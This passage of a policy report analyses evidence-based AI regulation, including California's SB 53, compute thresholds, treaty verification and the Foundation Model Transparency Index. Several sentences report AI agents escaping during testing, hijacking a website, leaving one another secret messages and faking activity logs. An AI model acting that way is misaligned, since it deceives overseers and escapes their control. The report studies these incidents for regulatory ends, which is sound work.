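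The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". It is hardest to resolve for catastrophic risks, because the first conclusive evidence could be the catastrophe itself. People disagree about what counts as evidence and what governments may do before they have enough of it, though hardly anyone wants to ignore it.

### How policy can produce evidence

Twenty scholars, many of them at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, published an article in *Science* in July 2025 on how evidence should inform AI policy. Rishi Bommasani was the first author, and Narayanan was a coauthor. The scholars point out that standards of evidence differ by field. Health officials prefer randomized trials, while economic officials act on forecasts because they can't run controlled experiments on a national economy. AI policy has no settled standard yet. The scholars recommend focusing on AI's marginal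 risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

They accepted that AI was already causing harm through scams, biased decisions and sexual images made without consent, but considered the evidence only partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. That was a fair summary at the time, though the Hugging Face breach a year later made the evidence on hacking much stronger.

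Most of their recommendations would produce more evidence. Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, and outside testers should disclose who paid them and how much access they had. Companies should tell the public, as well as regulators, about their safety practices. Somebody should collect reports of harm that occurs after release. Researchers who break a company's terms of service to test a model in good faith should have legal protection. The scholars also favor defenses that would be worth having anyway, such as more secure software.

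Their most useful idea, which they cover in only a few lines, is that lawmakers could adopt "if-then" protocols, deciding in advance what to do if a particular finding appears. Two legislators who disagree about whether an AI model will ever help a novice build a weapon could still agree on what to do if a test shows that a model can.

### Who controls the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already criticized an earlier version of this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They were responding to a 2024 essay by 17 of the same 20 scholars, who wrote that "highly committal" policy should address only risks that "meet a high evidentiary standard".

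Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A simple test can catch a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but subtle differences in how a chatbot describes members of that group are harder to catch. A government that demands strong evidence will tend to neglect the subtler problem, even if it does more damage.

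A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, at 95% confidence, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. But Challenger illustrates the problem of control even better, because engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and advised against the launch, and managers overruled them.

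Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and oil companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They print a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking, which asked Congress to wait for "reasonably positive evidence", and challenge readers to tell them apart. The comparison is clever but somewhat unfair, because researchers had counted the deaths of a great many smokers by 1965, and nobody had a comparable record of AI disasters in 2024.

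We also mostly remember the cases in which the skeptics were wrong. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. Congress instead required a warning label and more research, then dropped the label in 2000 after scientists concluded that the rats' cancers didn't indicate a danger to people.

Saccharin illustrates the distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban does. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks. Ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because they cost less and produce information. The paper lists 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By its count, in February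 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

One objection is that even paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of it. That does little to answer the objection for small companies, but a law could exempt them. Another objection is that information about risks will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but argue that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

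That answer is convincing if companies report honestly. But the paper itself points out that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents may turn up in court. A reporting rule could give employees another reason not to look for dangers. The paper proposes making every frontier developer keep records and letting courts compare them, so that a company with suspiciously thin records would stand out.

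The *Science* article suggests the two groups have moved closer. It doesn't repeat the demand for a high evidentiary standard, and it warns that companies have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It also lists company ties that the 2024 essay left out, an omission Casper and colleagues had criticized. The harder disagreement is over adopting substantive rules while the evidence is partial.

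### A worked decision

Suppose legislators fear an AI accident that would do $1 billion of damage. They think there is a 25% chance that the danger is real, in which case the probability of an accident is 20% a year. Otherwise the chance is zero. Their overall estimate is therefore 5% a year.

Lawmakers could pass a reporting rule that costs companies and the state $20 million a year and gives enough warning to prevent one accident in five. If the chance of a $1 billion accident is 5% a year, the rule would prevent an average of $10 million of damage a year (5% × 1/5 × $1 billion), for a net loss of $10 million a year.

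Lawmakers could also require safety tests that cost $60 million a year and prevent four accidents in five. If the danger is real, the tests prevent 20% × 4/5 × $1 billion, or $160 million, of damage, for a net gain of $100 million. If it isn't, the tests waste $60 million. With a 1/4 chance that the danger is real, the average result is (1/4 × $100 million) − (3/4 × $60 million), a loss of $20 million, so neither rule is worth passing when judged separately.

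But suppose a year of reports would also reveal whether the danger is real. Legislators could then require testing in the second year only if the danger was real. That option would be worth 1/4 × $100 million, or $25 million, on average. The table adds up one year of reporting and, where legislators choose it, one year of testing.

| Decision | If legislators would learn the truth anyway | If only the reports would reveal it |
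|---|---|---|
| Pass the reporting rule now | Gain of $15 million | Gain of $15 million |
| Wait a year | Gain of $25 million | Nothing |

So whether lawmakers should wait depends on whether the information would come out without the rule. If they expect researchers, journalists or the companies themselves to reveal it, they should wait. With these numbers, they should pass the rule if they see more than a 40% chance that nobody would reveal it otherwise.

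The size of the harm can matter even more. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, testing would prevent an average of $400 million a year for $60 million, and lawmakers would have no reason to wait for reports. Someone at Oxford who worries about catastrophe might see it roughly this way. But if the chance that the danger is real were one in 100 instead of one in four, a year's information would be worth only $1 million, and the original reporting rule would be a waste of money.

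The example also depends on the reports containing something useful. If the rule's definitions are so narrow that companies have nothing to report, the rule costs $20 million and legislators learn nothing from it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess whether those models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, and to keep the ability to shut the models down. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

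Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it that September. In his message, quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly, he objected that the bill wasn't informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the bill as an example of an overly aggressive safety law, according to Jotwell.

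Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, to lead a working group on what California should do instead. Zittrain was a senior adviser. The reviewers of the group's draft included Narayanan, Hadfield, Helen Toner of CSET and Jessica Newman of Berkeley's CLTC, so it heard from several university centers that disagree about AI.

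Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. They took no position on any bill but rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They would also accept evidence from simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with history. One such comparison is with ExxonMobil, whose researchers modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

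They also cite the Stern Review, a British government study that put the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at 1% of global GDP a year and the cost of inaction at 5% or more. These comparisons support acting on predictions only when the predictions are good. Physicists had a theory of chain reactions and climate scientists had a theory of warming, but nobody has an equally good theory of what the next AI model will do.

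The working group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know most about their models, so the group recommended that they disclose what they know and let others check it. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he had expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The table compares the group's main recommendations with the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws.

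| What the group recommended | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices and test results | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | Any standard that the framework must meet |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | A description of how the developer uses outside evaluators | A duty to use one, and the legal protection |
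| Protection for whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous channel inside large developers | Staff whose jobs don't involve managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Reporting of harm after release | Reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| Thresholds that change with the technology | Yearly advice from a state agency on the law's definitions | A way to change them without new legislation |

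Other California laws still protect employees who report illegal conduct but fall outside SB 53's definition of a whistleblower. SB 53 also goes beyond disclosure in one respect, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Lack of evidence doesn't explain all the gaps, since the working group had recommended some of the missing provisions. The July 2025 version of the bill still required outside audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the bill protects.

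### What SB 53 had produced by late 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the law's first big test. On August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain the difficulty with this threshold in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A report is meant to tell the state that something needs investigating, but a company may need to investigate for weeks before it knows whether an incident meets all of these conditions.

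The official may have spoken too soon. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks like deception, but the company is the first to judge whether it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The public learned about the breach without SB 53, because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, later asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

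Legislators got the information because the victim noticed the attack and both companies chose to talk, so this case supports waiting less than it seems to. In May, agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, and it became public only when Reuters reported it months later.

It is hard to tell what else the law has produced. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state doesn't have to publish annual summaries until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying. The frameworks are public, but according to the law's preamble, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily.

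Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill required developers to report autonomous behavior that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented anything. A shutdown switch helps only after someone notices that the agents have escaped, and the first annual audits might have come too late or missed the weakness.

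SB 53 is defensible as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes it as a way to generate evidence for later laws and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 covers.

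The later laws may come soon. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his office announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and broader incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI that designs its own successors. Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, one of the *Science* scholars, were among the advisers. These are still recommendations, and the state's new laws usually take effect the January after they pass (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

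SB 53 postponed the argument over binding rules by about a year. The delay may have been justified, because legislators know far more about escaped agents than they did in 2024, but they learned most of it from events that the law's reporting system missed. Congress could repeat the problem nationally, because the revised FRONTIER Act lacks binding safety standards and would also leave lawmakers to decide later how safe a model must be.

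A disclosure law could settle more of the argument if it included an if-then rule like those the *Science* scholars describe. For example, California could have required in 2025 that if a developer's model broke into another organization's computers during a test, the developer stop similar tests until an outside evaluator had approved its containment. A legislator who thought such a break-in was science fiction could have voted for that rule, expecting it never to apply.

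## Can technical tools make AI rules enforceable?

A rule requiring a developer to stop dangerous tests works only if someone can tell that the tests have stopped. A regulator who won't rely on the company's word needs a way to see what the company's computers are doing, and for many AI rules nobody has built one. This lack of tools is the main reason policy centers began working with machine learning groups.

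*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most powerful models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, but for many risks no test existed. Developers must also notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but nobody could detect when someone was training a large model. Other rules require companies to protect personal data, but attackers could get language models to repeat private details from their training data, and no robust defense existed.

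Rules like these can still be useful. Tax authorities can't watch every sale either, so they rely on records, informants and penalties. But an AI regulator often has nothing to check a company's report against, whereas a tax inspector can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements.

### The grid of open problems

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024, revised 2025) attempts to list the missing tools. Its 33 authors include Robert Trager of Oxford and Jessica Newman of Berkeley. They see three uses for technical AI governance, their term for such tools and the analysis behind them. It can identify where rules are needed, as when researchers who follow progress in video generation warn that convincing fakes are coming. It can help in choosing between rules, such as registration and disclosure. It can also make new kinds of rules practical. For example, better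 tests that need no access to a model's inner workings would let auditors examine models that developers keep closed.

The paper sorts the problems into a grid of six capacities (what someone governing AI has to be able to do) and four targets (the parts of AI development and use that the capacities apply to). For each of the first four capacities, the table gives one example per target. The other two capacities, which span all the targets, are operationalization (turning a legal or ethical goal into a technical requirement) and ecosystem monitoring (following how AI and its effects are changing).

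| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find copyrighted or harmful material | Tell AI training from other work | Test models reliably | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Open private datasets to auditors | Give academics computing power | Let outsiders examine closed models | Share usage logs without exposing users |
| Verification | Prove which data trained a model | Prove where a chip is and what it ran | Prove a model's claimed properties | Prove that the model in use passed its audit |
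| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft | Stop users removing safeguards |

The last verification cell matters to any city that requires audits of hiring software, because the city needs to know whether an employer is still running the model that passed. One possible tool is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can certify exactly which program it is running. The developer would load the whole system into enclaves, including the filters around the model, and the auditor would test it there. The enclaves would then issue a certificate for a public register. Each time the system scored an applicant, it would produce another certificate, and the applicant could check it against the registered one to see whether the developer had changed anything.

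Running everything in enclaves takes so much extra computing that the method currently suits only a few critical systems. Developers also update their models more often than auditors can test them, so most mismatches would probably come from routine updates. And the certificate covers only the software, so every certificate would still match even if an employer rejected some applicants before running the model.

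The cell on access to models covers how to examine a system that its developer won't hand over. Most outsiders have black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the internal calculations. Black-box tests can mislead and do little to explain a failure, but deeper access reveals more to thieves and competitors. Researchers have worked out the size of a commercial model's internal layers just from the scores it gave to possible next words, and customers who can fine-tune a model can sometimes remove its safeguards. Nobody has studied the levels in between well enough to say what research each would allow and what risk it would add. Companies also replace models without notice, so an auditor may not be able to repeat a test on the version that failed.

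None of this would make the hiring model fairer, which is how technical AI governance differs from alignment. Proving which model the employer ran only helps someone else enforce a decision about it. It also doesn't settle whether the employer should automate interviews at all, a question a sociotechnical researcher would ask. Reuel and colleagues treat these approaches as complementary and avoid judging whether any particular rule is desirable. They acknowledge that the approaches overlap, especially in security, where preventing the theft of a dangerous model both protects people directly and keeps thieves from evading the rules.

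### How an inspector would check a limit of 10²⁵ operations

Regulators often try to limit or monitor computing power because chips are physical objects and because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) explains, models generally improve predictably when developers use more of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds for training computation as a substitute for a shared safety standard, because AI safety is too undeveloped for states to agree on what would show that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of any model above a threshold.

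Suppose a law bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations without a license. (The AI Act uses the same number, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.) A company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company gets 40% of their maximum speed. Its cluster performs 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. It reaches the limit after 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

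To check this, an inspector has to know how many chips the company used, how fast they are, what share of that speed they reached and how long they ran. She can count the chips if the company lets her in. Their speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since many AI chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For the share of speed and the running time, she needs the company's logs. If they show that the chips ran at 30% of their full speed instead of 40%, the total after 29 days is 7.5 × 10²⁴ and the company hasn't broken the law.

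She also has to know that the chips were training one model rather than running a chatbot, simulating the climate or training two smaller models. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' workloads that might help her tell. But a customer could disguise the workload or split it among several providers.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips but can't reliably tell where a chip goes after it leaves the country. One proposed check is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. No signal travels more than about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the response arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within about 300 kilometers. A slower response proves little, because the network might be busy.

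Even if the company hides nothing, its total could differ from the inspector's. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. But developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which can increase the chips' work by up to a third. An inspector who counted everything the chips did could get 1.12 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit.

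A larger disagreement is over what counts as training. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask developers for two figures, one for the final training run and one that includes experiments. IBM told them that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. If computation is proportional to cost, the final run accounted for a third of the computation outside data processing. A developer with the same proportions could truthfully report 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the final run, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ with experiments and later training included. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which suggests more than the final run but doesn't settle whether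 failed experiments count.

People outside the companies can rarely do the calculation. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) finds that none of the leading models on her timeline has a figure from its developer, and that almost none from the past year has even a rough outside estimate. Where estimates exist, they can be wrong by a factor of 30. If the estimate is 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, a range too wide to show whether a developer crossed the threshold. Ritchie argues that companies could publish the numbers immediately, since they already have to know them for regulators.

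The threshold also works less well over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After two years, a developer could use only 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that had needed 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model. Chips get cheaper at the same time, so more companies with unremarkable models would cross the threshold. Lawmakers could lower it to catch the efficient models, but then they would also have to license more of the unremarkable ones.

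Rules about the chips themselves can fail in a similar way. American export controls announced in October 2022 defined the restricted chips by their specifications. Nvidia's A800 complied with the controls but could still do complex AI work, and it was a top seller in China until the US government tightened the rules a year later.

All this supports Heim and Koessler's view that regulators should use computing power to identify models for closer examination. It is a poor basis for a ban, because a company near the threshold has several honest ways to calculate a figure below it.

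### Checking another country's data centers

A national regulator can send inspectors with legal powers, but governments that distrust each other need a way to check compliance without them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this is possible under deliberately hard assumptions. It assumes that developers can train a large model across many small data centers, and that better algorithms may quickly make a given number of chips far more powerful. It also assumes that armies and spies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that.

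The table gives their judgment of what states could verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
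| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states can verify now resemble older ones. Countries already run joint projects and can see how their money is spent. Satellites can show them roughly what a rival is building. They can also arrange interviews with staff fairly quickly, though people may lie or give away secrets. Checking what AI chips are calculating is the new problem.

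Suppose country A wants to prove to country B that it is obeying a training limit, without showing B its code or data. Inspectors from both countries would first examine the hardware in A's data center, then monitor it so that nobody could secretly rewire it. As A's computers ran, the system would produce cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match the data if A changed it.

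A would then encrypt the real data and send it to a neutral data center that the two countries had built together and that neither could use to read the other's data. A program there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, then check it against the rules (using secret tests from B if necessary) and release only the result.

States could produce the commitments in two ways. They could start with the "confidential computing" functions that some leading AI chips already have, but they would still need the neutral data center and would have to find out whether the functions can withstand a determined government. Or they could attach new devices to the network to make commitments about all the traffic between chips. These devices are fairly simple, so both countries could help make them in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think separate devices of this kind might take as little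 as several months to design, build and install, but they say the cost and difficulty of using the network version at scale are unknown.

They are less hopeful about adding new verification functions to AI chips. It would take years for enough of the new chips to come into use, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China and the United States would therefore each have trouble confirming that the other's chips contained no hidden functions.

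The "yes" for data centers is a forecast about a system nobody has built, and it depends on governments wanting the system enough to pay for it. New ways of checking missiles set a precedent when they helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. But the commitments can show only what happened in data centers inspectors know about. States would have to find the others using satellites, records of chip sales and spies. They would also have to decide what to do about gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

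The neutral data center may be even harder to agree on. It would handle both countries' most valuable secrets, so every intelligence service would want to get into it, and it would have to be on some country's territory.

A training limit is also one of the easier rules to check, because the answer is a number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a harder one, under which states may widely deploy powerful models only after evaluating their risks and deeming them manageable. The neutral data center could confirm that a developer ran a particular test on a particular model, but not that the test was any good.

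### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A cheaper way to find out what companies are doing is to ask them and publish the answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has done this since 2023. Its researchers come mainly from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and include Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers score every answer separately (they agreed on 89% in 2025), and the company can then object or supply more information.

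Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. Changes in the index's methods and in the companies it covered also affected these scores. In 2023, the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, so companies could gain points by publishing new information. In 2025, they made several indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points.

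But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used for training. The developers of the models that outsiders think used the most computing power revealed the least, so the index doesn't help much with the threshold problem.

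There is decent evidence that scoring changed what companies published, at least at first. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, companies saw their first scores and then raised them by almost ten points on average, mostly by clarifying or adding to their disclosures. That year, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that, of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would secure their models, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to disclose their protections.

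But the pressure is weak. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. Companies can also decline to take part. Ten of the 23 that the researchers contacted in 2025 submitted nothing and received no score. IBM earned 95 points, the most in the index's history, but the index has no inspectors, so the score doesn't show that IBM's model is safe or that the company's answers are true.

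The project also tested an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, which searched for information alongside the human team on the six companies that the researchers scored without a report. On average, the agent found more than the humans did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It did best where the information was scattered across many documents and worst where the task required reading a few documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything. Anthropic was one of the six companies, which is a potential conflict of interest, but humans did the scoring.

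### People who work in both fields

Few people can both design a secure chip and understand what a treaty would require of it, and Oxford is trying to train more of them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance*, the initiative funds doctoral students in computer science and engineering who work on governance problems, and connects technical researchers with policy specialists at Oxford and elsewhere. A doctoral student who finds a way to check a chip's location can earn an engineering degree for that work, while a policy paper alone wouldn't usually count.

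The machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on technical AI governance in 2025, but the field is still small. Reuel, Trager, Ben Bucknall and Onni Aarne all worked on both the catalog of open problems and the Oxford verification report. This overlap helps the two projects fit together but leaves fewer people able to criticize them from outside. Governments also need people who understand this work, as Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued in 2024. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small and will struggle to use a verification tool that only its inventors understand.

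### Objections to technical tools

Some critics see this work as techno-solutionism, the habit of treating political problems as if technical fixes could solve them. Reuel and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that solving every problem in their catalog would not solve AI governance, and that no tool can decide, for example, which countries get a say in international rules. But a legislature can't enforce a limit that nobody can measure, so they have a fair point that progress on the technical problems can still make governance more robust.

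But tools can also influence what the rules require. A regulator that can easily test for one kind of fairness will probably enforce that kind, even if the people affected care more about another. Compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers partly because compute can be measured.

Surveillance is a more serious worry. A chip that can report what it is calculating could help a government watch its critics as well as its AI companies. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest hardware that only helps owners prove their own claims, with no remote monitoring or control. Governments could also exempt less powerful chips. These safeguards are fairly convincing for devices attached to large data centers, which few private individuals own. They are weaker for functions built into every advanced chip, because a later government could change the rules for chips people had already bought.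 Citizens would also have no inspector to check whether their own government was misusing the system, whereas two states that sign a treaty can watch each other for abuse.

Access and security also conflict, because anyone who can examine a model closely could leak or misuse it. Enclaves and neutral data centers are meant to ease this conflict by letting people test a model without seeing inside it. Harack and colleagues concede that no such system will be perfect, and the first item on their research list is finding the limits of confidential computing, especially against extremely sophisticated attacks.

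Until someone has done that work, regulators will have to decide case by case who gets access. For hiring software, they should probably favor broad access, since a stolen résumé scorer can do only limited damage and rejected applicants have a lot to gain from outside scrutiny. For a model that can break into well-defended networks, it makes more sense to start with a few vetted evaluators and require them to publish what they safely can.

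## Ties to technical alignment groups, and the gains and costs of a university home

Vetted evaluators mostly come from machine learning, because few lawyers or political scientists could find a weakness in a frontier model. Governance centers therefore need alignment groups to design tests and explain how models fail. If a legislator wanted every automated loan refusal to include the model's written reasoning, a lawyer might accept that as an explanation, but an alignment researcher would know that such reasoning can be misleading.

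Alignment groups need help in return. They can measure whether a model treats two applicants differently, but they can't tell whether the difference is unlawful or whether the public would tolerate it. They also usually don't know which official is drafting a rule. A few people have worked in both technical research and policy. Nitarshan Rajkumar was an AI researcher at Mila, then advised a British minister and co-founded what is now the AI Security Institute. He was later a visiting fellow at Oxford's initiative and a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice. Careers like this are rare, so the centers mostly rely on meetings and shared staff.

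### Workshops and joint posts

In 2025 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a workshop on TalkTuner, the dashboard that Boddy and Joseph adapted for their agency sliders. The dashboard shows users in real time what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their age or gender, and how those inferences can change its answers. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, computer scientists who helped create TalkTuner, led the workshop with Jonathan Zittrain, according to the center.

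Suppose a man asks a chatbot for career advice and the dashboard shows that the chatbot has classified him as a woman. A computer scientist can check whether correcting the guess changes the advice. The legal questions include whether the first answer was discrimination and whether a company can still claim ignorance once such a display exists. Participants also asked when this kind of transparency might reinforce bias or help people misuse a model. For example, someone who sees that a chatbot answers doctors more frankly could pretend to be one.

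The dashboard reads the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can build one only for models whose weights they can download. To look inside a closed model, a researcher usually has to work for its developer, and some professors do. David Duvenaud worked on Anthropic's alignment science team while holding a five-year chair, which runs until 2029, at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Roger Grosse, who has a similar chair, was on Anthropic's alignment team until the summer of 2024.

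A professor on a company's payroll might go easy on it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud co-wrote around the time he worked at Anthropic, argues that aligning individual systems isn't enough. That argument probably wasn't especially welcome to a company that sells aligned systems, which is mildly reassuring. But the paper is about AI in general, and an employee would find it harder to publish a finding that Anthropic's own tests were weak.

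Some doctoral students in the social sciences have tried to map the ties between universities and companies. They chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students linked every pair of coauthors and gave each link a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. Each link has a weight of 1 on a two-author paper and 0.1 on a paper with 101 authors. This only partly corrects for very long author lists, because each person on the 101-author paper has 100 links, with a total weight of 10.

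More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions, but elite universities were much better connected to other well-connected institutions. The students conclude that the companies are fairly insular. People with several affiliations made up less than 10% of authors, but more than 60% of the top quarter when authors were ranked by how often they lay on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Most people with several affiliations had changed jobs in mid-career.

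That last finding partly follows from how the measure works. Anyone with only one paper in the sample scores zero as a link, because their co-authors are all linked to one another already. One paper also can't show that someone has changed jobs. The comparison is therefore to some extent between people with several papers and people with one. Roytburg and Miller's figure for their best-connected authors had a similar weakness.

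The students published their list of papers and asked readers to point out mistakes. Readers mostly told them that 200 papers was too few. One noted that MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers by itself. Fellows and mentors may list the universities where they study or work as their affiliations, so work done at a nonprofit can look like university work. The students accepted that this might explain some of the universities' apparent importance and said they would check. A separate history of the field, *A genealogy of AI safety*, names Anthropic as the most connected node, though it traces how research directions developed as well as who works on them. The finding that universities are central is therefore provisional.

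### The safe harbor proposal

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Academics therefore have to study models that companies built. They can download an open model, use a closed one as customers do, or apply to the company's research program, though the company may not reply.

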